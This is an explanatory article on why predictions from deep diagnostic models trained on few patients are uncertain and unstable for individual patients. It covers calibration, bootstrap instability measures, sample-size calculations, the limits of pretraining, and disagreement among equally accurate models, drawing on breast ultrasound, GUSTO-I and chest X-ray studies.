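# Uncertainty in deep learning models for medical diagnosis trained on few patients

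## What does a deep diagnostic model report, and what does it leave out?

A deep diagnostic model is a computer program that converts a patient's scan or medical record into a probability of disease. Its core is a neural network, which does simple arithmetic in a long chain of layers, and "deep" refers to the number of layers. Developers train the network by running it on past patients with known diagnoses and adjusting the numbers in its arithmetic until the outputs roughly match those diagnoses. The resulting model depends on who those patients were, on settings the developers fixed, and on random numbers used during training. The clinician usually sees one figure per patient.

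Large general-purpose AI systems now score highly on simulated diagnostic cases. The system in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) found the expected diagnosis in 83% of complex cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). A classifier fitted to one sample of patients is narrower and depends far more on who was in that sample.

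### From pixels to a referral

An invented patient, a woman of 52, has a lump in her breast. A radiologist records an ultrasound image, and the clinic's software passes it to a classifier whose developers trained and tested it on 500 images of breast lesions, a third of them malignant. That is a realistic size for such a dataset. *HyFormer-Net* (2025) reports that the Breast Ultrasound Images dataset (BUSI), one of the most commonly used public collections, holds 780 images from 600 women, including 133 images of normal tissue. *Application of YOLO-v7 and YOLO-v8 Transfer Learning Models in Breast Lesion Classification* started with BUSI's 647 lesion images and kept 457 after discarding duplicates, images of other body parts and a few with a biopsy needle in view.

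For the network the image is a grid of numbers, 50,176 brightness values if it measures 224 pixels a side. The first layer multiplies each small patch by a set of weights and adds up the products; the sum is large where the patch contains, say, an edge of a certain slant. Negative sums become zero. The next layer does the same to the sums of the layer before it, and so on, until the last layer produces a single raw score. Suppose it comes out at 1.39. The logistic function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

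p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.39)) ≈ 0.80

(With three or more possible diagnoses, networks use a generalisation called the softmax.) The screen shows 0.80. This clinic refers every patient who scores 0.30 or higher for a biopsy, so it refers the woman.

That threshold is set outside the network and reflects how many needless procedures the clinic will accept to catch one cancer. It differs between diseases. For ovarian tumours, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, use the common threshold of 0.1, which means accepting up to nine needless referrals for each cancer found.

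### How training sets the weights

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the loss, which measures the model's error in training, is usually cross-entropy. For an output p, it equals −ln p if the lesion was malignant and −ln(1 − p) if it was benign. An output of 0.80 gives a loss of 0.22 when the woman has cancer and 1.61 when she does not, and an output of 0.99 for a benign lesion gives 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over the training images. This average serves as an estimate of the average loss over all future patients, which nobody can compute, and the two can differ greatly when the sample is small.

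Training starts with random weights. The program takes a batch of perhaps 16 images, computes the loss, and works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves to the next batch. The developers stop after dozens of passes through the images.

A *parameter*, or weight, is a number the model learns from data, such as the multiplier on one pixel of a patch. A *hyperparameter* is a setting the developers fix before or around training, such as the learning rate, which is the size of each nudge to the weights. The *random seed* is the number that starts the random number generator, so seeds 17 and 18 give different initial weights and a different order of images. Parameters can vastly outnumber patients. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning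 for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) fitted a modest network to simulated patients with five measurements each. The network has 33,841 parameters, while a logistic regression on the same measurements has six. The smaller of their two training sets had 500 patients.

A network with that many weights can fit its training images almost perfectly and still fail on new ones, so developers divide their data. *WDFFU-Mamba* (2025), a network that outlines breast tumours, uses a common split of 70% of the images for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Its developers saved the weights that did best on the validation images, then measured performance on the test images. Developers may also use the validation set to choose hyperparameters. They must keep the test set out of all such choices because it stands in for new patients.

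With 500 images, this scheme leaves 75 for testing, about 25 of them malignant. Finding one more or one fewer cancer changes the sensitivity, the share of cancers found, by four percentage points. Published test sets can be nearly as small. The BUSI test set in *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision* (2026) has 117 images, 31 of which show malignant lesions. The way the data are split can also inflate the result. BUSI has more images than women, and *HyFormer-Net* splits it by image, so one view of a woman can be in the training set and another in the test set.

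### What 0.80 leaves open

Developers usually report how well the scores rank patients. The *AUC* (area under the curve, also called the c-statistic) is the chance that the model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because only the order counts, dividing every score by ten leaves the AUC unchanged, even though the woman's 0.80 becomes 0.08. *Calibration*, which the AUC doesn't measure, is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of all patients given a 20% probability have the disease. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. According to an uncertainty tutorial by the medical-imaging group Creatis-Myriad, they tend to be overconfident even when wrong, so the last layer's output is a poor measure of confidence until somebody has checked it.

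Suppose somebody has tested the model and found an AUC of 0.92 and good calibration. The patient's score of 0.80 still comes from one build of the model, and neither result shows what score another build would give her. Imagine that the model scores two women with cancer 0.80 and 0.25, and that a rebuilt model swaps their scores and leaves everyone else's unchanged. At the clinic's threshold of 0.30, a different woman now goes home without a biopsy. The AUC, average loss, accuracy and calibration are all the same as before, because they depend on which scores go with which diagnoses, not on which patient receives each score.

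If four of five earlier patients with similar images had cancer, the natural estimate of the probability of cancer is 0.80. The estimate is the same if 800 of 1,000 did, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.99 for the five patients and from about 0.77 to 0.82 for the thousand. The classifier's screen shows only the estimate. The figure 0.80 expresses doubt about the woman's diagnosis, but it doesn't show how much the estimate would change if the developers started again.

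The remaining vocabulary mostly concerns that movement, and what people do about it.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Predictive uncertainty | Everything that leaves a given patient's diagnosis open once the model has processed the patient's data |
| Parameter uncertainty | The part that arises because the training data fit many settings of the weights |
| Instability | Variation in one patient's prediction when developers rebuild the model from another sample of the same size or in another training run |
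| Predictive multiplicity | The existence of equally good models that give the same patient different diagnoses |
| Ensemble | Several separately trained models whose predictions developers combine or compare |
| Prediction set | A list of diagnoses built to contain the true one with a stated frequency |
| Coverage | The share of patients whose true diagnosis lies in the prediction set |
| Abstention | The withholding of a result so that a person decides |
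| Answer rate | The share of patients for whom the model does give a result |

### Chance and ignorance

Some of the doubt about whether the woman has cancer would remain however many patients with images like hers researchers studied. This is called *aleatoric* uncertainty, and the part that more data or knowledge would reduce is called *epistemic*. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines the aleatoric part as the variance of the outcome among cases with the same input. If exactly 80% of all women with such an image have cancer, that variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A perfect model would then also report 0.80, and one in five women with that score would have a benign lump. Any difference between the classifier's figure and the perfect model's is epistemic uncertainty.

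The boundary depends on what one measures. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a die, whose roll is pure chance until someone measures its position and every rotation and can predict the result. Similarly, a biopsy removes most of the chance from the woman's case, though nothing in her breast has changed. For a related reason, Barreñada and colleagues deny that a patient has one true risk. The woman belongs to the group of women with this image and also to the smaller group with this image and her age, and each group has its own cancer rate.

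The distinction is still useful in practice. Creatis-Myriad advises treating high aleatoric uncertainty as a reason to order another test, and high epistemic uncertainty as a reason to distrust the model on this patient. But more data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, as the textbook rule says it does. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs an example in which the rule fails. A hidden fact decides the outcome for one type of case, but the training data contain only another type, for which that fact is irrelevant. A million more training cases of the same kind leave the prediction for the missing type at fifty-fifty, while one case of the missing type settles it. The example is artificial, but a milder version looks familiar from medicine. If the missing type makes up one case in 5,000, Young's bounds imply that 500 further cases would reduce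 the uncertainty by almost nothing.

### Seven sources of uncertainty

The uncertainty about this woman's diagnosis has seven sources: the patient, the measurement, the labels, the sample, the hyperparameters, the random seed and a change of hospital. The aleatoric uncertainty comes from the patient, since benign and malignant lumps can look alike on ultrasound.

Measurement is another source of uncertainty. *Curated benchmark dataset for ultrasound based breast lesion analysis* (Pawłowska, Ćwierz-Pieńkowska and colleagues, 2024) points out that ultrasound depends heavily on its operator. In that dataset, the radiologists chose the frequency and gain for each patient. A colleague scanning the same breast ten minutes later would have produced a different image, and the same model would have given it a different score. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga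 López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025) lists similar problems in other kinds of data, including reconstruction artefacts in MRI, varying dose in X-rays and missing values in electronic records.

Labels are the diagnoses attached to the training images, and some are wrong. Pawłowska and colleagues report that more than 40% of BUSI's images have significant defects, including duplicates that sometimes have different labels. Gruber and colleagues show that a model trained on faulty labels gives the true probability of malignancy plus the probability of a false "malignant" label minus that of a false "benign" label. If 5% of the labels in each class are flipped at random, a true probability of 0.80 becomes 0.77, and 0.10 becomes 0.14. The errors cancel only when both kinds are equally likely for a given image, and a larger sample does not remove the bias.

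If a different 500 women had come to the clinic, training would have produced different weights. Barreñada and colleagues call this estimation uncertainty, and of their categories it is the one a larger sample reduces most. What they call model uncertainty comes from the choice of model type, inputs and hyperparameters, some of which another competent team would have chosen differently. The random seed is the easiest source to overlook because classical statistics hardly needs one. A logistic regression fitted with a standard solver generally gives the same answer every time, but neural networks do not. Miller and Blume obtained different risks for the same patient from the same data by changing only the seed.

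Moving a model to another hospital can also change the scanners and the mix of cases. The second dataset in *HyFormer-Net* comes from a different centre and a Siemens scanner, and 61% of its images show normal tissue, against 17% in BUSI. In *Application of YOLO-v7 and YOLO-v8 Transfer Learning Models in Breast Lesion Classification*, 41 radiologists at one centre used 19 machines from seven manufacturers, and about one lesion in five was malignant. In the invented classifier's training data, it was one in three. That difference halves the odds of cancer before anyone looks at the image, from 1:2 to 1:4. If benign and malignant lesions each look the same in both places, the odds after looking halve too, from 4:1 to 2:1. A well-calibrated 0.80 should then read 0.67, but the network cannot make that correction by itself.

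### When is a sample small?

The number of diseased patients often matters more than the total, a point *AI in Cancer Prognosis* makes about models of cancer outcome. Five hundred patients from a breast clinic may include 160 cancers, while the same number from a screening programme in which 1% have the disease would include about five, too few for any method to learn much about cancer.

The number of patients needed also depends on the task. For a regression with ten parameters, a disease prevalence of 37% and an expected AUC of 0.88, Barreñada and colleagues give a minimum of 359 patients. *Clinical and Laboratory Prediction of Histopathologically Complicated Acute Appendicitis* had more than that, with 500 patients, 111 of them with the complication, but it considered 50 candidate parameters. With a prevalence of 22% and the study's own estimate of achievable performance, the same kind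 of calculation gave a minimum of about 1,540 patients, including 340 complicated cases, so the study had about a third of the patients it needed.

No such formula exists for deep networks. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* notes that machine learning typically needs more data than regression, and that developers rarely justify the amount they have. *Scaling behaviours of deep learning and linear algorithms* compares the two methods at predicting stroke severity. Linear methods did better than deep learning with 100 training patients, and deep learning had no detectable advantage with 300. With 900, deep learning did slightly better, explaining 36% of the variation in severity in one cohort, against 34% for linear methods. These thresholds may not apply to breast ultrasound.

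### Why medical collections are often small

Privacy is the obstacle that comes up most often. Hospital archives store scans with the patient's identity attached, and the standard file format, DICOM, has fields for name, address and mother's birth name. Lizzi, Retico and Fantacci (2023), in *Deep Learning and Medical Image Analysis*, explain that this information is hard to remove because manufacturers add private fields they do not fully document. Some of these fields can identify a patient, while others hold technical settings that developers need. Institutional policies slow the process further. A single hospital also sees relatively few patients with any one condition, as *A review of deep learning for brain tumor analysis in MRI* observes, so the data are spread across many small datasets that consent rules make hard to combine.

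Labelling takes specialists' time. Lizzi and colleagues calculate that marking every point of one ordinary lung CT scan means classifying more than 26 million elements. A diagnosis for the whole image is quicker to record, but it needs reliable evidence. Pawłowska and colleagues accepted only tumours with a pathological diagnosis or more than two years of follow-up, and their collection, BrEaST, has 256 patients. The other public breast-ultrasound sets in their comparison have 100, 163, 180, 232 and 780 cases. The numbers are higher across medical imaging, where half the studies in *Deep learning approaches for classification tasks* used between 1,000 and 10,000 images, though one patient can supply several.

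Pooling datasets helps when each has few patients. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) combined 20 public and private datasets, totalling 9,941 patients and 18,660 images. However, the pooled data mixed different scanners and labelling habits, and the public sets lacked complete descriptions of the lesions in radiologists' standard terms. Even with pooling, rare tumours can remain rare. The 98 cancers in BrEaST include one lymphoma, one metaplastic carcinoma and one apocrine carcinoma, and a network cannot learn from a single example how much such tumours vary.

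## How much does a small sample leave undecided about one patient?

The developers could most reliably measure how much the 0.80 given to the woman with the breast lump depends on their 500 images by collecting 500 new images and retraining the model, many times, but few clinics could do this. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) describe an alternative that uses only the patients already in the dataset.

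### Rebuilding the model from the same patients

The substitute is the bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it:

1. Use the finished model to compute a risk for every patient in the development data.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from those patients at random, with replacement, so that some enter it several times and others not at all.
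3. Build a new model on the new sample, repeating the whole original procedure, including any selection of predictors and tuning of hyperparameters.
4. Use the new model to compute a risk for every patient in the original data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 rebuilt models.
6. Store each patient's original prediction beside the 200 or more new ones.
7. Summarise the spread for each patient.

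Each new sample leaves out about 37% of the patients on average. It has to be the same size as the original because instability depends on sample size. Step 3 is where developers are tempted to take shortcuts, which hide instability. In one of Riley and Collins's examples, the developers of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) set aside 300 of 752 patients to correct its probabilities. A patient's estimated risk moved by 0.045 on average when the bootstrap included that split, compared with 0.019 for a forest built on all 752 patients.

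That average movement is the *mean absolute prediction error*, or MAPE. For a patient i with original prediction p_i and predictions p_1i to p_Bi from B rebuilt models, it is

MAPE_i = (|p_1i − p_i| + … + |p_Bi − p_i|) / B

The *classification instability index* is the share of rebuilt models that put the patient on the other side of the decision threshold from the original model. Suppose five rebuilt classifiers give the woman with the breast lump probabilities of 0.91, 0.85, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.25. Their distances from the original model's 0.80 average 0.19, which is her MAPE. One of the five, 0.25, is below the clinic's threshold of 0.30, so her index is 0.2.

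"Error" is slightly misleading here, because nobody knows the woman's true risk and the formula measures only distance from the first model's prediction. For the same reason, Riley and Collins avoid calling the middle 95% of the rebuilt predictions a confidence interval. The bootstrap also cannot add kinds of patients the clinic never saw, and it may understate the instability when the sample is small or unrepresentative.

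### Forty thousand heart attacks, then five hundred

GUSTO-I, a trial from the early 1990s, recorded whether 40,830 people were alive 30 days after a heart attack. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) uses these data to predict death from eight predictors, such as age and blood pressure. The model is a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which shrinks the weights and can drop weak predictors. The paper then repeats the analysis with only 500 of the patients.

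| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2,851 | 35 |
| c-statistic | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Range across rebuilt models for a patient given 0.2 | about 0.15 to 0.25 | about 0 to 0.8 |
| Average MAPE | 0.0028 | 0.023 |
| Largest MAPE for any patient | 0.027 | 0.14 |

A patient given a risk of 0.2 by the small model could have received almost any estimate, from negligible to very high, even though the model's c-statistic is slightly better. The average MAPE is only 0.023 because just 7% of these patients died, so most have risks near zero that can vary little. With a treatment threshold of 0.1, some patients at 0.2 had a 15–20% chance that another model would have put them below the threshold.

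The c-statistic stays steady because it is calculated from many pairs of patients, each with one who died and one who lived. With 35 deaths and 465 survivors there are 16,275 pairs, and each survivor appears in only 35 of them. If a rebuilt model moved one survivor from the lowest risk in the dataset to the highest, the c-statistic would fall by about 0.002 at most. When many patients' risks change at once, some pairs become wrongly ranked while others become correctly ranked, so much of the change cancels. Across the models rebuilt from 500 patients, 95% of the c-statistics lay between 0.77 and 0.82, but the calibration curves varied widely.

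The same gap appears in a real imaging study. *MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly* (Ruiz, Mateu-Estivill and colleagues, 2026) used scans of 49 patients with acromegaly, a hormonal disease usually caused by a pituitary tumour, to predict who would respond to a drug. A logistic regression on three image features reached an AUC of 0.798, but its average MAPE was 0.176 and its average classification instability was 26.3%. For six of the 49 patients, most of the rebuilt models contradicted the original model's prediction.

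### From the average patient to one patient

In a simulation, researchers can draw fresh samples, which a bootstrap only imitates, and they know the true risks. Riley and Collins simulated a population in which half the people have the outcome, one measurement predicts it and ten others are noise. They drew 1,000 samples at each of several sizes from 50 to 5,000, fitted a lasso regression to each sample, and applied every model to the same 100,000 people.

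With 100 patients per sample, 95% of the models gave an average predicted risk in the population between 0.42 and 0.58, which is a tolerable spread. For a subgroup with low values of the useful measurement, the average mostly ranged from 0.1 to 0.3, so one model's estimate could be three times another's. For one person whose true risk was about 0.5, the predictions ranged from 0.14 to 0.85.

The average predicted risk becomes stable at a much smaller sample size than the predictions for individual patients. With 50 patients, the average ranged from 0.36 to 0.64, and most of the individuals examined could get almost any risk between 0 and 1. With 5,000, the average ranged only from 0.49 to 0.51, but a person with a true risk of 0.5 could still get a prediction about 0.1 too high or too low.

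### What a minimum sample size guarantees

One of the sizes in that simulation was 385, the recommended minimum. The figure comes from a textbook formula for estimating a proportion of 0.5 to within 0.05:

(1.96 / 0.05)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 385

Nothing in it refers to any particular patient. At 385 the calibration curves had settled down and individual predictions had not.

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, set out what the usual minimum is for. It should be large enough to estimate the overall risk precisely, to keep the predictors' weights from being much exaggerated, and to keep the model's fit in its own data close to its fit in new patients. All of these are averages over a population. To find out what a given sample size means for individuals, they use a result from the theory of logistic regression. If x is the list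 of a patient's measurements, then

variance of the patient's log-odds = x I⁻¹ xᵀ / n

Here n is the number of patients in the development data, and I is Fisher's unit information matrix, which is roughly how much information one average patient adds about the weights. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard deviations and converting back to a probability gives a 95% interval. Developers can calculate this interval before they collect any data if they can guess the mix of patients and the approximate weights, for instance from an earlier model.

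Their kidney example concerns intensive-care patients at risk of acute kidney injury. The minimum sample size for a model with nine predictors is 511 patients. At that size, the expected intervals for a patient's risk are 0.17 wide on average and as wide as 0.81 for some patients. Someone with a true risk of 0.2 typically gets an interval from about 0.1 to 0.4. With the available dataset of 20,413 patients, the average width falls to 0.027. Having 40 times as many patients makes the intervals about 6.3 times narrower (the square root of 40), so halving a patient's interval takes about four times the data.

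An interval's width depends on the patient's measurements (x in the formula) as well as the sample size (n). Patients with unusual measurements get wider intervals, so adding a predictor can widen the intervals for the people it was meant to describe better. When Riley and colleagues left ethnicity out of the kidney model and used 511 patients, the average interval was 0.17 wide for both White and Asian patients. Adding ethnicity raised the minimum sample size to 795. At that size, the average width was 0.13 for White patients, who made up 72% of the dataset, and 0.35 for Asian patients, who made up 2%.

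### Why the numbers do not carry over to deep networks

The formula needs the inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. With data on 500 patients, that matrix has a rank of at most 500, so it has no inverse if the network has tens of thousands of weights. The theory also assumes a single best fit, but a network has many. Researchers therefore cannot use a minimum sample size for regression to judge how many patients a network needs.

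Simulation can replace the formula. In *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026) assume a plausible true model, generate 1,000 training sets from it, and build a model on each using the method the developers plan to use. They tried this for complications of pre-eclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy, with 456 patients, the minimum sample size for regression.

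| Method | Average width of a patient's 95% interval | Average distance from the true risk | c-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.25 | 0.051 | 0.75 |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 0.21 | 0.090 | 0.72 |
| Random forest, deep trees | 0.52 | 0.112 | 0.69 |
| Gradient boosting, deep trees | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

Gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, left the typical patient's risk almost entirely undecided. The comparison favours regression, since the assumed true model was itself a logistic regression. The shallow forest had the narrowest intervals, but its predictions were further from the truth than those of regression because it pulled everyone towards the average. Stable predictions are useful only if the model also separates patients correctly, since a model that gave every woman the same risk would be perfectly stable.

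None of these methods is a deep network, but Miller and Blume compared networks with regression, again on data simulated from a logistic model. For patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, training sets of 500 patients gave intervals 0.26 wide for logistic regression and 0.49 wide for the network with 33,841 weights, though accuracy was about 73% for both. With 5,000 patients, the widths fell to 0.08 for regression and between 0.13 and 0.15 for the networks. The networks were also less stable than regression on real GUSTO-I patients. Some of a network's instability is unrelated to the sample. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that small changes in training are enough to alter individual predictions.

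Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, ran the bootstrap on small networks. On GUSTO-I, a conventionally trained network's predictions differed by 0.059 on average from the median of its 200 rebuilt versions. That is a large difference when 7% of patients die, but it is hard to interpret because something besides sampling probably contributed to it. For 87% of patients, the original network was further from the median than at least 95% of the rebuilt ones, which should happen for only about 5% of patients if the original were another draw from the same process. Matijevic and Yau also trained a network with a penalty for deviating from the rebuilt models, which reduced the average difference to 0.019 at a similar AUC.

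The method is even harder to apply to an image classifier. Training a large network 200 times takes a lot of computation. Resampling also puts several copies of the same patient's images in the data, and unless the developers keep all the copies on the same side of the split between training and validation, they will validate the network on images it was trained on.

### Does pretraining solve the problem?

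To address this, developers of medical image models now start from a *foundation model* rather than from random weights. A foundation model is a network already trained on a very large collection of images, often without diagnoses. The developers then *fine-tune* it, which means they continue the training on their own few labelled patients. If the network already represents edges, textures and organs, much less has to be learned from the 500 patients.

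The argument has support when it comes to average accuracy. *nnFoundation* (2026) compared a pretrained radiology network with one trained from scratch at outlining structures in scans. Pretraining helped on a bowel task with a tenth of the fine-tuning data, where overlap with the correct outline was 0.636, against 0.568 from scratch (1 is perfect). On another task with all the data, the two networks were about level, at 0.815 and 0.819.

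The small sample still mattered after pretraining. In *Impact of Pretraining Length, Model Size, and Annotation Budget* (2026), a study of radiotherapy scans, the number of labelled cases clearly affected the AUC of pretrained models. *Impact of Clinical Image Quality on Efficient Foundation Model Finetuning* (2025) found that a pretrained prostate MRI model needed far fewer labelled cases than one trained from scratch, but this advantage depended on the quality of the labelled images and on whether it matched that of the test images. The choice of patients for a small fine-tuning set therefore still matters. *Towards Generalist Intelligence in Dentistry* (2025) accounted for this by repeating its small-sample experiments on five random selections of training images.

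Studies that report spread find different amounts of it. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) fine-tuned RETFound, a foundation model for images of the retina, to detect glaucoma. On the small PAPILA dataset, three random seeds gave AUCs of 0.827, 0.834 and 0.837, but different divisions of the patients into training and test groups gave AUCs from 0.787 to 0.899. Some of that wider range must come from the small test groups rather than from the model, but the AUCs alone don't show how much. Some other pretrained models are more sensitive to the seed. Of four chest X-ray models in *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), two hardly changed, while a third, CheXWorld, had an AUC of 0.616 with one seed and averaged 0.579 over three others. *MVC-Bench* (2026) tested medical models that combine images and text, and found that calibration error varied about ten times as much between seeds for the least steady model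 as for the steadiest.

Fine-tuning can also make a model's results more consistent but less accurate. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) adapted a pretrained network to a cheap handheld ultrasound probe, using between 2 and 27 patients. Smaller learning rates reduced the spread between repeated runs but made the measurements worse, because the network had barely learned from the new images. A developer who looked only at spread would therefore have chosen the wrong learning rate, though the task here was measurement rather than diagnosis.

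The spreads reported in these classification studies all describe a score calculated over many patients. GUSTO-I shows that such a score can stay steady while individual predicted risks vary from one end of the scale to the other. To find out whether pretraining makes individual predictions more stable, developers would have to bootstrap the fine-tuning step and report each patient's range. This would still miss any error that every fine-tuned version inherits from the pretrained weights, because those weights would stay fixed. Pretraining is a good reason to expect better accuracy from 500 patients, but it is still a conjecture that it solves the instability of individual predictions.

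### When an unstable model still does good

One could also accept the instability but argue that it matters little. Doctors prescribe statins to people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease exceeds 10%. Riley, Pate and colleagues grant that such a rule may lower the rate of disease across a country as long as the people it selects are at higher risk on average, even if a model trained on another sample would have selected somewhat different people.

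Uncertainty about a patient's risk need not affect the decision when the whole range lies on one side of the threshold. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* describes a model in which a child with a predicted risk of 0.2 had a range from 0.10 to 0.30. The threshold for high risk was 0.08, so the child counted as high-risk across the whole range. For a model of foot ulcers in diabetes, the usual population-level criteria give a minimum of 453 patients. With that sample size, the Fisher-information method gives the people at highest risk, 0.49, an interval from 0.28 to 0.70. Narrowing everyone's interval to 0.1 would take 9,126 patients, but if preventive treatment starts at a risk of 0.06, the extra 8,673 would change few decisions. If the treatment were costly enough to justify a threshold of 0.2, the study would need about 1,224 patients.

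Population benefit can also flatter a model. The usual measure is *net benefit*, which credits each patient correctly treated and subtracts a penalty for each one treated needlessly:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The threshold t sets the size of the penalty. In the pre-eclampsia simulation, t was 0.5 and 68% of the women had complications, so treating every woman without any model had a net benefit of 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. A logistic regression built on only 75 women gave intervals 0.66 wide on average. Its net benefit was also 0.36, which is 88% of the true model's 0.41 but no better than treating everyone.

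The reply is weakest for patients near the threshold. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted equation puts his risk at 0.051, but the average of his bootstrap predictions is 0.047, which points to no biopsy. The reply also fails when there is no population to average over. A model that is right about players in general doesn't help a team doctor who wants to know whether one player is likely to be injured.

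## Why do equally accurate models disagree about the same patient?

Bootstrapping changes which patients are in the training data, but a network's predictions also change when its developers retrain it on the same patients. Zech, Forde and Littman showed this early on in *Individual predictions matter* (2019), using CheXNet, a network for detecting 14 findings on chest X-rays, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. They retrained it 50 times on the same 78,468 images, with the same hyperparameters and pretrained starting weights, changing only the order of the images.

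For each test image and finding, Zech and colleagues divided the highest of the 50 probabilities by the lowest. The natural logarithm of that ratio averaged 2.45, so the highest probability was typically almost twelve times the lowest (e^2.45 ≈ 11.6). This ratio can exaggerate the disagreement, because most of the findings are rare and a rise from 0.001 to 0.012 changes no decision. They also ranked each probability among all the predictions for the same finding, which gives stronger evidence of disagreement. An image's highest and lowest ranks were 43 percentile points apart on average, and one patient's predicted risk of pneumonia ranged from the 48th percentile to the 95th.

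This disagreement barely showed in the AUC. For fluid around the lungs, the highest probability was again about eleven times the lowest, but the AUCs differed by only 0.004 when the best and worst runs were excluded.

The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of an image's 50 probabilities divided by their mean, averaged 0.543. It fell to 0.169 when Zech and colleagues averaged the models in groups of ten. Averaging ten unrelated errors should shrink them by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of 10), which would give 0.172, so the image order seems to have caused unrelated errors around a shared mean, and averaging cannot correct that mean if it is wrong.

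Collecting more patients narrows the range of models that fit the data, but this experiment shows that the range can still be wide for a deep network, even with 78,468 images.

### How the data leave the answer open

According to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), models trained on identical data can disagree when the type of model is not convex and the training involves chance. In a convex problem such as logistic regression, the loss is shaped like a single bowl, and every sensible method ends up at the bottom. A network's loss has many valleys of similar depth, and the starting weights and the order of the images determine which one the training reaches.

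A toy version of the breast classifier shows why the valleys matter to a patient. Suppose it uses two features, a jagged margin and a dark shadow behind the lump, each recorded as 1 or 0:

raw score = a × margin + b × shadow − 1.5

Suppose also that every training image has both features or neither. Then any weights a and b that add up to 3 fit the data equally well. A lump with both features gets a raw score of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82, and a lump with neither gets a probability of 0.18. Now suppose a new patient's lump has a jagged margin but no shadow. Her probability is 0.82 if a = 3 and b = 0, 0.50 if the weights are equal, and 0.18 if a = 0 and b = 3. A test set drawn from the same clinic as the training data cannot show which model is right, because it contains nobody like her.

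Real features overlap less neatly, and a real network has thousands of them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. Researchers call the collection of such models the *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Models in this set can make different predictions for the same patient, which is called predictive multiplicity.

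With few patients, predictions still depend more on which patients are in the training sample than on the random seed. In their abstract, Miller and Blume describe the variation from chance in training as comparable to the variation from drawing new patients, but the two differed clearly in their simulation with 500 patients. For people with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, the larger network's predictions spanned a range of 0.14 when only the seed changed and 0.49 when the training sample changed. A range of 0.14 is enough to move someone from 0.25 to 0.39, across the breast clinic's threshold of 0.30.

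### Half of the breast images

The largest experiment on this question in medical imaging is in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, by Lockfisch and colleagues. They trained 1,500 networks on five types of image: blood cells, abdominal CT, retinal scans, chest X-rays and the BUSI breast ultrasounds. In the main experiment, they trained 50 models for each of the 20 combinations of four network designs and five image types. Only the random starting weights of the last layer, which turns the network's features into a diagnosis, varied among the 50. The other layers started from weights pretrained on ordinary photographs, and training then adjusted all the layers.

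An image counts as affected if the 50 models do not all give it the same diagnosis. The most consistent combination was the ConvNeXt design applied to blood cells, with 1.2% of images affected. When the EfficientNetB2 design was applied to breast ultrasound, 50% of images were affected.

Sample size does not fully explain how often models disagree. There were 11,959 training images of blood cells and only 546 of breasts, but blood cells are also easier to classify, with an accuracy of about 99%. Two models picked at random still disagreed on 4% to 6% of the retinal scans, which had 97,477 training images, eight times as many as the blood cells.

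The 50% includes images on which only one model disagreed with the rest. Any two random EfficientNetB2 models disagreed less often, giving different diagnoses for about 11% of the breast images. A clinic that replaced one of these models with another would therefore change roughly one diagnosis in nine, and the accuracy figures would not show which ones.

Using a larger network did not increase disagreement. Lockfisch and colleagues used the remaining 500 models to compare two versions of EfficientNet, with 5.3 million and 19.5 million weights. On breast ultrasound, the larger version raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. Where accuracy hardly changed, agreement hardly changed either, although the images that the models disagreed on were different. This does not necessarily contradict Miller and Blume's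 finding that networks are less stable than regression, because they compared models of about equal accuracy, and both networks here already had far more weights than training images.

### When is one model better than another?

On breast ultrasound, the accuracy of one design varied by up to 16 percentage points between models. However, the test set has only 156 images, which may be too few to choose the best of the 50 models reliably and keep only that one.

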